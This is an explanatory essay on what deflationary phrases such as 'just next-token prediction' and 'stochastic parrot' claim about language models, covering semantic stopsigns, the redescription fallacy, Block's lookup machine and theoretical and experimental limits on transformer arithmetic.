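# "Just next-token prediction" and "stochastic parrot": what these phrases claim about language models, and when they only end the discussion

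## What the phrases are, and what it means for a phrase to stop inquiry

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and its competitors, is a computer program that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time, each time calculating which token is likely to come next given all the text before it. People disagree sharply about how much these programs can do and whether they understand anything, and they conduct a good deal of that disagreement in short phrases such as "just predicting the next token", "only autocomplete" and "stochastic parrot". These phrases are deflationary, meaning that they present a language model as less than it appears, usually with "just", "only" or "merely". Some people use them to make a claim that could be checked, while others use them to end the discussion.

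The phrases have different origins. "Autocomplete" is the name of the phone feature that suggests the next word, and its use for language models doesn't seem to have been coined by any one person. "Stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means random) comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In February 2023, Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG of the web" in the *New Yorker*, referring to the image format that saves space by discarding detail. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, discusses the parrot, the JPEG and several other metaphors. "Next-token predictor" began as a technical description of training, but by 2024 it had become a slogan for dismissing the models. *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* (Gomes and Shyam, 2024) treats it and "stochastic parrot"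 as the two prominent slogans of this kind.

### One phrase, two answers

Suppose two people are asked whether a given language model can multiply two eight-digit numbers without a calculator. An optimist might say yes, because the model just predicts the next token, and a good enough predictor will continue correctly after the equals sign until it has given the whole product. A sceptic might say no, because the model just predicts the next token, and so it will give something that only looks like a product. Both accept the same description of the model, but they disagree about what a program has to do internally to predict well, and how far training has brought this model towards doing it. The description can be true without settling either point, so they still have to test whether the model can multiply.

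Researchers have run tests of this sort, and the results depend on many things. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer) on addition and multiplication of numbers with one to ten digits. Each model got 50 problems at each length and 32 attempts at each problem. In ordinary base ten, every model got every addition right at least once, including eight-digit sums. In base seven, where a column carries at seven instead of ten, the smallest model failed every attempt at multiplication once the numbers reached seven digits. On six-digit multiplication in base seven, a larger model from the same family succeeded 14% of the time on the first attempt and solved 84% of the problems within 32 attempts. One success in 32 is a generous standard, since users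 normally want the first answer to be right. But all of these models are next-token predictors, both when they got every problem right and when they got none.

The same model can succeed or fail at a task depending on its prompt. *Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that multiplied three-digit by two-digit numbers with and without a worked method in its prompt. Without the method, it got one of three problems right, and gave 26,911 for 299 × 89, which is 26,611. With the method, it got all three right. Three problems are far too few to measure how much the method helps, but they illustrate that "can it multiply?" has no answer until the conditions are specified, and the phrase doesn't specify any.

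### What the training consists of

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and produces, such as a word, part of a word, or a piece of a number. Developers divide text into tokens in different ways. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) note in *Close enough?* that Meta's Llama 3 treats a number of up to three digits as one token, while Alibaba's Qwen models take numbers digit by digit. The product of two eight-digit numbers has fifteen or sixteen digits, so writing it by "predicting the next token" takes Llama 3 five or six predictions in a row and a Qwen model fifteen or sixteen.

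In the first and largest stage of training, pretraining, developers take an enormous collection of text and have the model assign a probability to every possible next token at each position. They then compare those probabilities with the token that actually came next. The score is the loss:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum, over all N tokens, of log p(next token | preceding text)

Suppose the text reads "12 × 12 = 144", and "144" is one token. If the model gave "144" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.99, it adds 0.01. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the average. The formula has no term for arithmetic, grammar or truth, but it doesn't exclude them, since a method that gives the right product also lowers the loss wherever a product appears in the text.

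A language model's loss is a weaker guide to what it can do than one might expect. Barak compares two versions of GPT-3, the model that OpenAI described in 2020. The version with 13 billion parameters had a loss of 1.97, and the version with 175 billion had a loss of 1.73. These losses correspond to roughly a 14% and a 17.7% chance of guessing the next token (as geometric averages), so the larger model was only a little better at prediction. But its accuracy on three-digit subtraction was 94.2%, compared with 9.2% for the smaller one. Gomes and Shyam make the more general point that researchers can use known laws to forecast the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data, but cannot use them to forecast scores on reasoning tests.

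A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam paper. Developers usually then post-train the model, which means training it further on examples of instructions and good replies, on human preferences between replies, or on problems whose answers a program can check. Part of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Nearly all models in public chat services have been post-trained. They still produce one token at a time, but next-token prediction is not the only training that shaped them. People who say "next-token prediction" do not always mean the same thing by it.

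There are 90 million eight-digit numbers, and so about 8.1 quadrillion ordered pairs of them. No collection of text contains more than a tiny fraction of these pairs, so a model that multiplied them reliably could not be looking the answers up. Success on cases that were not in the training data is called generalization. It is harder when the cases are out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ from the training data in kind and not only in the particular example. If the training problems stop at four digits, a new four-digit problem is an ordinary test and an eight-digit problem is out-of-distribution. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) reports that standard transformers (the network design behind most language models) have a success rate close to zero when the numbers are longer than those in training, and that adding parameters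 does not fix this.

### Stopsigns and the prediction test

A semantic stopsign is a word or phrase that somebody treats as an answer, and so stops asking, though it explains nothing further. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, described the idea in *Semantic Stopsigns* (2007). He took it from Jonathan Wallace, who had suggested that "God!", as an answer to what caused the universe, works as a traffic signal to think no further. Yudkowsky's secular example is an acquaintance who answered every hard question about future technology with "Liberal democracy!" That answer might have been right, but the acquaintance never asked the obvious next question, which was how well democracies had coped with problems of that difficulty.

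*Personal examples of semantic stopsigns* (2013) gives the everyday example "humans are stupid", which people say after some blunder and which ends the search for the often reasonable chain of decisions that led to it. "It's a language model, what did you expect?" ends the search in the same way when a model multiplies two numbers incorrectly. One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that nobody has time to ask every next question, and that the mark of a stopsign is a refusal to ask rather than a failure to. That amendment seems fair, and it means that somebody who says "it just predicts tokens" and then drops the subject has not necessarily put up a stopsign.

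In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* (2007), Yudkowsky proposed testing whether a claim has any content by asking what it leads one to expect or, better, what must not happen if it is true. Under this prediction test, a claim that rules out no observation predicts nothing. Two people may disagree about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is near, yet both expect a recorder left by the tree to make the same recording. A student who learns from a professor that a novelist is "retropositional" expects nothing new from the novels.

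The test allows claims about things nobody can see. In Yudkowsky's example, a bowling ball falls from a building about 120 metres tall. Gravity is invisible, but someone who believes in it expects to hear the crash five seconds later. Claims about the hidden workings of a language model can pass the test in the same way. The test also has to be applied to a particular question. "It just predicts the next token" rules out a human typist behind the screen, but it is compatible with both a right and a wrong answer to the eight-digit multiplication, which was the matter in dispute.

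Deflationary phrases are a rather odd way to stop inquiry. The classic example of an explanation that stops inquiry, in Yudkowsky's *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* (2007), is vitalism, the theory that a special force, the *élan vital*, sets living matter apart from dead matter. The theory gave no mechanism for this force, and its believers were proud of how far it lay beyond science. Next-token prediction, by contrast, is a real procedure with a formula, and people who invoke it want less mystery. If the phrase stops inquiry, it is because listeners feel they already have the mechanism, and so don't ask how the program arrives at the right token when it does.

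### Two faults that people run together

A phrase can predict nothing or stop people from asking further questions, and each fault occurs without the other. The entry *semantic stopsign* in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum for discussions of rationality, combines the two by defining a stopsign as a meaningless, generic explanation that also kills curiosity.

Vitalism shows how a claim can predict something and still end questioning. Yudkowsky treats the *élan vital* as a curiosity-stopper that fits any observation. But his own post mentions that Friedrich Wöhler's synthesis of urea was a heavy blow to the theory, and readers pointed out that a theory compatible with every observation could not be damaged by one. Vitalism did rule something out, since vitalists held that plain chemistry could not make the products of living bodies. Yudkowsky granted that this was a fair point, though he held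 that the theory still failed to predict details and quantities. Similarly, a sceptic might say that a next-token predictor will certainly fail at eight digits, so there is no reason to try it. This is a legitimate prediction, but it ends the inquiry because it makes checking seem pointless.

Bolton and colleagues provide the reverse case, a weak explanation that did not stop inquiry. They call it largely unsurprising that language models are unreliable at arithmetic, given that the models are "probabilistic" and built for fluent language. Calling the models probabilistic explains very little. A probabilistic program can put nearly all its probability on the right answer, and in their own experiments the five small models always gave their most probable token, so random sampling did not cause the errors. They tested the models on 16,991 multiplication problems and found that when Qwen3.5-2B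 got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit matched the right one in being odd or even 92.7% of the time, where chance would give about 44%. Its wrong answers missed by only 1.1% on average. Llama and Gemma models of similar size showed no such preference for parity. Nobody could have predicted these results from the word "probabilistic", and the researchers now want to look inside the models for the cause.

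Yudkowsky insists that no word is a stopsign in itself, and that what matters is the effect it has on a particular person. "It fails at multiplication because it was trained to predict the next token" is a stopsign when the speaker then changes the subject. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) turns nearly the same claim into a hypothesis. The paper examines the internals of a model that had learned multi-digit multiplication by a special training method, and finds that it had picked up long-range dependencies, the links between each digit of the product and the distant digits that determine it. The diagnosis is that the usual next-token loss does not push a model towards those links. This can be tested, because it implies that a model given a suitable extra push in training should learn to multiply. The paper reports a simple case in which one does.

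Others dispute the diagnosis. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* points out that the long multiplication children learn proceeds in small local steps, each using two digits and a carry, and attributes the problem to how the computation is laid out. An experiment could show either side to be wrong.

Calling a phrase a stopsign can also end inquiry. Yudkowsky warned against using "Oh, it's just a stopsign!" as an all-purpose reply to unwelcome views, and an enthusiast who answers every mention of parrots that way has stopped asking questions too. A better reply is the remedy in the LessWrong entry, which is to forbid the word for a while and see what the speaker says instead. Without "just predicts the next token", the sceptic about multiplication might predict that accuracy will fall towards zero as the numbers grow, even with a worked method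 in the prompt, and the optimist can dispute that prediction.

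## The inference from "it is only X" to "it cannot do Y"

The sceptic who expects a language model to fail at multiplication because "it just predicts the next token" is moving from a description of the model to a limit on what it can do. That takes two premises:

1. The system's operation is only X.
2. Nothing that is only X can do Y.
3. Therefore, the system cannot do Y.

X might be next-token prediction, statistics or matrix multiplication (the arithmetic on large grids of numbers that makes up most of a neural network's work). Y might be multiplying, reasoning or understanding. If both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. But people usually state only the first premise, that the model is only X, which is the less controversial one. They leave listeners to supply the second, that nothing which is only X can do Y, although it is the only premise that connects X with Y.

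How hard the second premise is to defend depends on Y. If anyone can observe Y, a single counterexample refutes the premise. "Nothing that only predicts tokens can add two eight-digit numbers" is false if the eight reasoning models that Liu and colleagues tested count as token predictors, because all of them managed such sums. A sceptic could answer that those models had further training and so were never only token predictors, but that gives up the first premise. If Y is understanding, nobody can produce a counterexample that everyone accepts, because people disagree about what would count as one. Defending the premise then means explaining what understanding requires and why X can't provide it.

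"Only" also has two senses here. It can mean that every step the system takes is a case of X, which makes the first premise easy to accept but leaves the second doubtful. Every move in chess only moves a piece, yet some series of moves end in checkmate. Or "only" can mean that X is all there is to say about what the system does. Then the second premise is trivially true, but the first assumes what the argument is supposed to prove, since anyone who thinks a model reasons *by* predicting tokens will reject it. The argument tends to persuade people who accept the first premise in the first sense of "only" and then draw the conclusion using the second sense.

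### The Redescription Fallacy

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this kind of argument the "Redescription Fallacy". A critic commits it by concluding that a system cannot model a cognitive capacity just because its operations can be explained in less abstract and more deflationary terms. Their examples are a piano, which can be described as hammers striking strings even though it produces harmony, and a brain, which can be described as a collection of neural firings. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the similar example of a picture that is stored as 1s and 0s but can still show a red flower.

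These examples show only that a low-level description doesn't always rule out a high-level one. A piano's hammers also strike strings when a cat walks over the keys, and a file of random noise is also 1s and 0s. We have to look at how the parts are arranged to find out whether the notes form a harmony or the file shows a flower. Millière and Buckner accept this. They ask whether a model's operations, "when appropriately organized", can implement the same processes or algorithms as the mind, and they think the answer depends on experiments.

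They also say that a legitimate version of the argument requires evidence that a system of the kind described is inherently incapable of implementing the capacity. Sometimes this evidence is easy to get. An n-gram model, an older kind of language model, predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences. If the model uses only the two preceding words and has to continue "The keys that my brother left on the kitchen table", it gives "are" the same probability as it would if the sentence had begun with "The key", because the last two words are "kitchen table" in both cases. No amount of training text can fix this. So "It only counts three-word sequences, so it can't make a verb agree with a distant subject" is a good argument of the form "it is only X, so it cannot do Y".

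"It only predicts the next token" doesn't support the same kind of inference, because it is true both of the n-gram model and of a transformer, which can use thousands of earlier tokens at once. Millière and Buckner say that facts about a model's architecture, training objective, size and training data are often not enough to settle what it can do, and that researchers also need to study the trained model's behaviour and inner workings. The n-gram model is an exception, because its architecture alone was enough to settle the question.

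### Why stop at "next-token predictor"?

Other writers dispute the first premise. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes running a small, pure text predictor on a laptop. Prompted about the president in 1880, it produced invented political history in the style of a textbook. Piper points out that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't do this and are not simply next-token predictors.

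Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, defend the same conclusion with two philosophical arguments. They first ask why a reductionist would stop at "next-token predictor". At a lower level the model only does linear algebra, so a reductionist could just as well call it a number cruncher that has nothing to do with words. Hardly anybody does, they argue, because developers adjusted the numbers in order to predict tokens, and this aim makes the system a token predictor as well as a number cruncher. But anyone who reasons like this has accepted that what developers optimize a system for helps determine what it is, and developers keep optimizing after pretraining ends.

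This leads to the paper's argument that a product's function can change when its maker adapts it to a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds to make it a better one. WD-40 was designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that the company ever changed it to lubricate better, so the paper classes it as "just a water displacer". Language models resemble Play-Doh because developers train them further to answer questions, give advice and adopt an agreeable tone.

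The argument seems right about what chatbots are for, but it is less informative about what they can do. Even if WD-40 is just a water displacer, it still lubricates a stiff hinge, so being "just X" in this sense doesn't prevent something from doing Y. Likewise, a base model with no further training would be just a next-token predictor, but that wouldn't settle whether it could multiply.

They also argue that next-token prediction cannot explain why models have different abilities. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice both predict tokens, so next-token prediction cannot explain why the first is good on 1970s pitchers and bad on whisking eggs. They compare explaining models this way to the "gene's-eye view" in biology, the theory that natural selection acts only on genes. Some genetic elements spread by copying themselves even though they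 disrupt the rest of the genome, and to understand them biologists have to consider selection on the genome as well as on the element. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, which get copied, from interactors, which deal with the world and so determine which replicators survive. In their comparison, the model assembles tokens, and its learned network of associations among tokens explains why the result is a sensible paragraph.

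A defender of "just next-token prediction" can easily explain the baseball example by saying that one model was trained on text about baseball and the other on text about baking. This explanation relies on facts about the training data, which supports the claim that the phrase explains little by itself. But relying on those facts doesn't show that anyone needs to describe the models as advisers or question-answerers. The paper's own higher-level description, "token network mapping devices", is also rather vague, and would apply both to a model that can multiply and to one that can't.

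More surprisingly, the paper does not question the second premise. It says that if language models were just next-token predictors, it would be hard to see how they could pose an existential threat. This inference from "only X" to "cannot do Y" needs as much support as any other. Murray Shanahan, whom the paper quotes as a proponent of the view it opposes, does not make it. He calls next-token prediction an engineering fact about these models, and finds it noteworthy that such prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems they have not seen before.

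### Two ways to debunk a mind

So far Y could be any capacity, but many people who use deflationary phrases are denying that language models have minds. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), by Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, examines two strategies for defending that denial. (Two of the four authors work at Google, which sells such models.) The paper uses "inflationists" for people who accept at least some attributions of mental states to language models, and "deflationists" for people who reject all such attributions. Grzankowski and colleagues think that coherent, apparently knowledgeable conversation is a reason to attribute a mind unless something defeats that reason, and both strategies are attempts to defeat it.

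One argument against attributing a capacity to a model appeals to the model's lack of robustness. If a student does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but performs at chance on other instructors' tests, the tutor begins to suspect that the student memorized the answers. Likewise, a model with some capacity should succeed across the tasks for which that capacity is enough. When a model fails at some of these tasks, we should become less confident that the capacity explains its successes.

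The paper replies that failure can have a cause other than incapacity. Models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few tokens rather than letters, so this is closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning. People also fail in odd ways. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although it was Noah's Ark. Language models have made a comparable mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the injured son, saying "that boy is my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother, and models kept giving this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. It is also unclear how different a test problem must be from the training data to count as new, and which departures from human performance matter. Human beliefs tend to produce discomfort when evidence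 goes against them, but it doesn't follow that a system without discomfort has no beliefs.

These replies limit the robustness strategy but don't defeat it. Its conclusion was only that we should become less confident, and a long run of failures on slightly altered problems would still justify that. Arguing from failures also doesn't require the unstated premise that nothing of a certain kind could ever succeed.

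The other strategy, which the paper calls etiological, appeals to causes, either how developers trained the model or how it produces its output. Some of these arguments are meant to show that we don't need mental states to explain the output. For example, a model's training data contain many descriptions of conscious experience, so we can explain its reports of experience without supposing that it has any. Likewise, successful next-token prediction already explains a model's apparent assertions, so we don't need to mention beliefs. Other arguments are meant to show that the causes rule out the mental state. One is that understanding language requires a history of modelling what other speakers intend, which next-word training doesn't provide. Another is that pain requires a body, and matrix multiplication doesn't involve one.

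For a superfluity argument to work, the low-level explanation must compete with the mental one and be better than it. The paper gives reasons to doubt that it usually meets either condition. We can explain why someone reaches for a glass in terms of neurons or in terms of thirst, and most people don't think they have to choose. Predicting the next token after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself be a logical task, so training on prediction doesn't compete with learning logic. The low-level explanation is simpler, but it fits every output the model could produce. For example, a model might pass a test of whether it can work out that a character in a story has a false belief. If it passed because it has a general ability to track beliefs, it should pass other tests of that ability. If it passed by superficial pattern matching, small changes to the story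 should confuse it. "It predicts the next token" is compatible with both, so the mental explanation does better on the prediction test here.

The paper concedes that training on human descriptions of experience plausibly competes with the hypothesis that a model is conscious, because the training completely explains why the model talks as if it were. This seems right, and it shows why a blanket reply to deflationists fails. An explanation of why a model says it is in pain can be complete without the model being in pain. But if a model reliably gives the right product of two numbers it has never seen together, an explanation of its success has to include some way of getting the right product.

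Exclusion arguments have a different weakness, which is that they depend on claims about what a mental state requires, and cognitive scientists still dispute many of these. The pain argument works only if pain requires a body. The argument about speakers' intentions must also show that models don't learn to represent those intentions. Some researchers think it plausible that models do, especially when developers train them on human preferences. That is a reason to doubt the deflationist's claim, but it is not evidence that any particular model represents anybody's intentions.

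The paper ends with a view it calls modest inflationism. On this view, people's readiness to talk about what models know, believe and want is some evidence that the words apply, though a very simple chatbot can fool people and other evidence can override their impressions. The words must also have a meaning that doesn't demand much. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, for example, treated a belief as an internal state that has a content and plays the right causal role, and a language model might have such states. The paper is much more cautious about consciousness, which seems to demand far more. One objection is that the view is trivial, because any model that meets a thin definition of belief has beliefs by that definition. The paper replies that Fodor's account picks out a real kind of mental state, even if human belief involves more. A deflationist could accept every fact about these states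 and still refuse to call them beliefs, but that dispute would be mostly about a word, and researchers can investigate whether a model has states with the right causal role.

### Comparisons with evolution and with people

Some of Piper's readers objected that chatbots' later training only adds layers to a machine that still runs on next-token prediction. In February 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that this objection confuses levels of optimization.

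According to Alexander, nested optimization processes produced the human brain. The outermost, evolution, favoured genomes that led to survival and reproduction. The genome cannot contain everything a person needs, such as the words of their native language, so evolution produced brains that learn. Alexander takes the most powerful learning method to be predictive coding, a neuroscientific theory in which the brain constantly predicts what its senses will deliver next and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. For AI, companies take the place of evolution, and next-token prediction takes the place of predictive coding. People doing a maths problem think about steps such as carrying the one. They aren't thinking about reproduction, and they don't feel that they are predicting anything. Similarly, training a model to predict tokens doesn't mean that its internal processes consist of thoughts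 about which token is likely. Alexander supports this with a study by researchers at Anthropic, who found that a model tracks its position in a line of text with an elaborate geometrical scheme.

The distinction between what a process selects for and what it produces is sound, but some parts of the comparison are weaker than others. Alexander admits that the evolutionary version is slightly off, because it matches the outer process in humans with the inner one in AI. The predictive coding version matches the levels properly, but it depends on a theory of the brain that might be wrong or incomplete. The learners also differ in that a child can drop a cup to see what happens, whereas a model in pretraining reads a fixed text and cannot affect what comes next. Later training by trial and error reduces this difference but does not remove it.

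The main problem with the comparison is that it doesn't show that AIs think. Alexander says that both humans and AIs have something that looks like "good, normal thinking" at a level between the training process and the strange low-level machinery. But selection for reproduction produced both people, who can do arithmetic, and jellyfish, which can't. Next-token prediction likewise shaped both the strongest and the weakest of the models that Liu and colleagues tested. Knowing a model's training objective is therefore not enough to tell us whether it thinks.

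Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a cruder comparison with people when he tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Taken as an argument, this is an objection to the second premise. If people are stochastic parrots and people understand things, then being a stochastic parrot doesn't prevent understanding. The argument works only if the phrase is true of people in the same sense as it is of language models.

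Emily Bender, the linguist who co-wrote the paper that introduced "stochastic parrot", denies that it is. In an interview published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), one interviewer mentioned a philosophy professor who had joked that he, too, thinks one word after another. Bender replied that when people encounter a language they know, they always experience the form (the string of sounds or letters) together with hypotheses about what the speaker was trying to convey. A language model's training data, by contrast, contain only form, as sequences of letters. She thinks Altman belittles human beings in his tweet to make bigger claims for his products.

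This is hard to deny about people, who find it very difficult to look at a word in their own language and see only the shapes. So producing words one at a time is not enough to make people parrots in Bender's sense, and Altman's slogan gives no other reason to think they are. But her reply doesn't establish the second premise. Getting from "it had only form to learn from" to "it cannot understand" requires a further argument that meaning cannot be learned from form alone. Bender and Alexander Koller tried to supply that argument in 2020.

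Bender (2024), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of 'AI'*, responds differently to people who ask how they can know that she isn't a stochastic parrot herself. She won't talk with anyone who doesn't take her humanity as an axiom. Her position is understandable, and it is a reason not to ask her the question. But her answer doesn't settle how similar the processing in people and models is, which someone could ask while taking everyone's humanity for granted.

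### Block's machine

A better case for the deflationist starts from how a system is organized. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can reply sensibly in any typed conversation lasting an hour or less. A large team of programmers lists every possible conversation of that length in which one party's replies are sensible, and the machine stores the list. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way until the hour is up.

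The machine's replies are perfectly sensible, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and Millière and Buckner report that philosophers generally agree that it isn't intelligent. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it. He claims only that at least one kind of processing is too poor to qualify, not that intelligent beings must resemble us. If Martians behaved as we do through quite different mental processes, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

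Block says that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, even though people programmed it. His machine is different because a programmer thought of each reply in advance, so if it makes a clever pun, the credit goes to whoever wrote the pun down. But in a footnote he adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced the list, because its processing is of the most elementary sort. His reason for calling it unintelligent is therefore that it finds a stored reply and does nothing else. Someone committing the Redescription Fallacy would instead say that the machine is only tape, or only symbols, and therefore cannot think.

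Nobody could build Block's machine. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical twenty-word sentences, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. If an hour's conversation takes about a hundred such sentences, there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible strings, more than there are particles in the universe. Even for conversations of only 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) counts 10<sup>400</sup> entries. Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is refuting a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. That is a fair reply to someone who holds the definition, but it doesn't support a deflationist's claim that an actual language model is such a machine. *Understanding AI* (2024) accepts that the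 human-like version is only a logical possibility, but argues that it still shows behaviour alone can never completely settle whether a system understands. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) points out that behaviour can still be good evidence when researchers design their tests to reveal the processing behind it.

A model could also be a partial version of Block's machine, storing many answers and retrieving them when it gets a familiar question. Millière and Buckner take this possibility seriously. Neural networks can memorize millions of examples with random labels, where there is no principle to learn, and a student who has found the answer key online can get full marks without understanding anything. They propose treating "it is a mere lookup table" as the default hypothesis, and argue that the evidence is enough to reject it, since language models can also blend patterns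 from their training data into new output. *Representation in large language models* (2025) likewise finds the lookup-table view highly implausible in the cases it discusses, but warns that the usual tests don't always show conclusively how a model works.

Eight-digit multiplication shows how much the organization matters. A complete table would need an entry for each of the 8.1 quadrillion pairs, or roughly 8,000 for every parameter of a model with a trillion parameters. Children use a table of 100 one-digit products and a procedure for shifting, carrying and adding. A program could use either method, and a critic could say of either that it "just looks things up". The program with the complete table can't solve nine-digit problems, but the one with the small table and the procedure can multiply numbers of any length, as long as it has room to write. A language model might do something between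 the two, or something else. If a critic can show that it works like the complete table, "it only looks things up, so it can't multiply longer numbers" is a good argument.

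## Four things "next-token prediction" can mean

People use "it only predicts the next token" to make at least four different claims. This makes it harder to check than "it only looks things up", which describes what happens inside a model and can be tested by examining the model. They may be describing the model's output procedure (it produces text one token at a time), its training objective (developers trained it to give high probability to the token that comes next), its internal mechanism (all it works out is which token comes next) or its function (the finished product continues text). Some of these descriptions fit a chatbot sold in 2026 better than others, and some rule out much more.

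### The output procedure

When a language model writes, a simple program picks the next token, usually at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Nearly all chatbots still work this way in 2026. The exceptions include diffusion language models, such as Inception Labs' Mercury, which start with a text full of gaps and fill in many at once over several rounds.

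One might suppose that a system that commits itself to one token at a time can't produce everything that a system composing whole texts can. A basic rule of probability, the chain rule, shows that it can. *Large Language Models* states the rule for sequences of any length:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In words, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

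Suppose a writer writes two-word menu entries, choosing both words together, and half of them are "hot soup", 10% are "cold soup" and 40% are "cold beer". To match these proportions one word at a time, a program should start with "hot" half the time and "cold" half the time. After "hot" it should always write "soup". After "cold" it should write "soup" with probability 0.2 and "beer" with probability 0.8. Like the writer, it then produces "cold soup" with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and "cold beer" with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and never produces "hot beer".

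The same method works for any collection of texts. For each token, we add up the probabilities of all the texts that begin with the earlier tokens followed by this one, and divide by the total for all the texts that begin with the earlier tokens. When we multiply these fractions together, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving the probability of the whole text. To always give the right product of two numbers, a system gives each correct digit a probability of 1. So producing one token at a time doesn't rule out any text, however clever or carefully planned.

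The chain rule guarantees that the right probabilities exist, but not that a program can calculate them in a reasonable time. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of texts that state a large number and then its two prime factors. A program can produce such texts quickly by choosing two primes, multiplying them and writing the product first. But a model that could calculate the right probabilities for what follows "The prime factors of this number are" could factor the number. Cryptographers assume that no efficient program can do this for large enough products of two random primes. If they are right, an efficient next-token predictor will almost never complete these texts correctly once the numbers are large enough.

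The same difficulty arises with other kinds of text. One-way functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and most cryptography depends on them. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) shows that if such functions exist, a program can efficiently generate some kinds of text, and even compress them as far as is theoretically possible, but every efficient next-token predictor predicts them badly. The predictor's excess loss grows at least in proportion to the length of the text.

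Writing from left to right has these limits, but a model that can make notes before it answers avoids some of them. It could choose two primes, multiply them in its notes, and then write the sentence with the product first. It still couldn't find the primes if somebody else supplied the product, but neither could any other efficient program.

### How much a model can compute before each token

A sceptic can make a better argument from the amount of work a model does for each token. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. A longer input gives each layer more to do in parallel but doesn't add layers. The model therefore takes the same number of successive steps to choose a token whether the question is "What is 2 + 2?" or a page-long logic puzzle.

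In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) compared transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. They considered circuits whose depth stays the same however long the input becomes, and whose gates only count their inputs and compare the count with a threshold. They proved that such circuits can do anything a transformer does in one pass, assuming the transformer stores its numbers with limited precision. The problems these circuits can solve form a class called TC<sup>0</sup>. If some widely believed conjectures are true, TC<sup>0</sup> doesn't include the problems of solving systems of linear equations or deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. A transformer then can't solve these problems exactly in one pass once they are large enough, and further training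 wouldn't help.

This is a good argument from what a model is to what it can't do, but it is narrow. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may still solve small cases, and that their result doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output. A chatbot does that whenever it writes more than one token. The result also can't explain why models fail to multiply eight-digit numbers, since threshold circuits of fixed depth can multiply.

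In a later paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal asked how much more a transformer can compute if it writes intermediate tokens before it answers. This depends on how the number of these tokens grows with the length of the input. If it grows only as the logarithm of the length, the transformer gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can do anything that a finite automaton (a machine that reads symbols one by one and switches between a fixed number of states) can do. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which computer scientists usually treat as the problems that a computer can solve efficiently. These results assume a slightly idealized transformer. They show that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them or that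 running the model for so long would be practical.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this limit with a task that amounts to turning an object through a series of rotations and naming which of 60 orientations it ends in. Small transformers that had learned to write down the orientation after every rotation got every answer right, even with 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced these notes with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Models trained to answer without notes managed only shorter series. Accuracy collapsed by 16 rotations in models with two layers and by 64 in models with four, while models with eight layers were still right 88.6% of the time at 64. Reinforcement learning didn't remove the limit. On 32 rotations, models trained with it scored between 71% and 80% with their notes and no better than chance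 without them.

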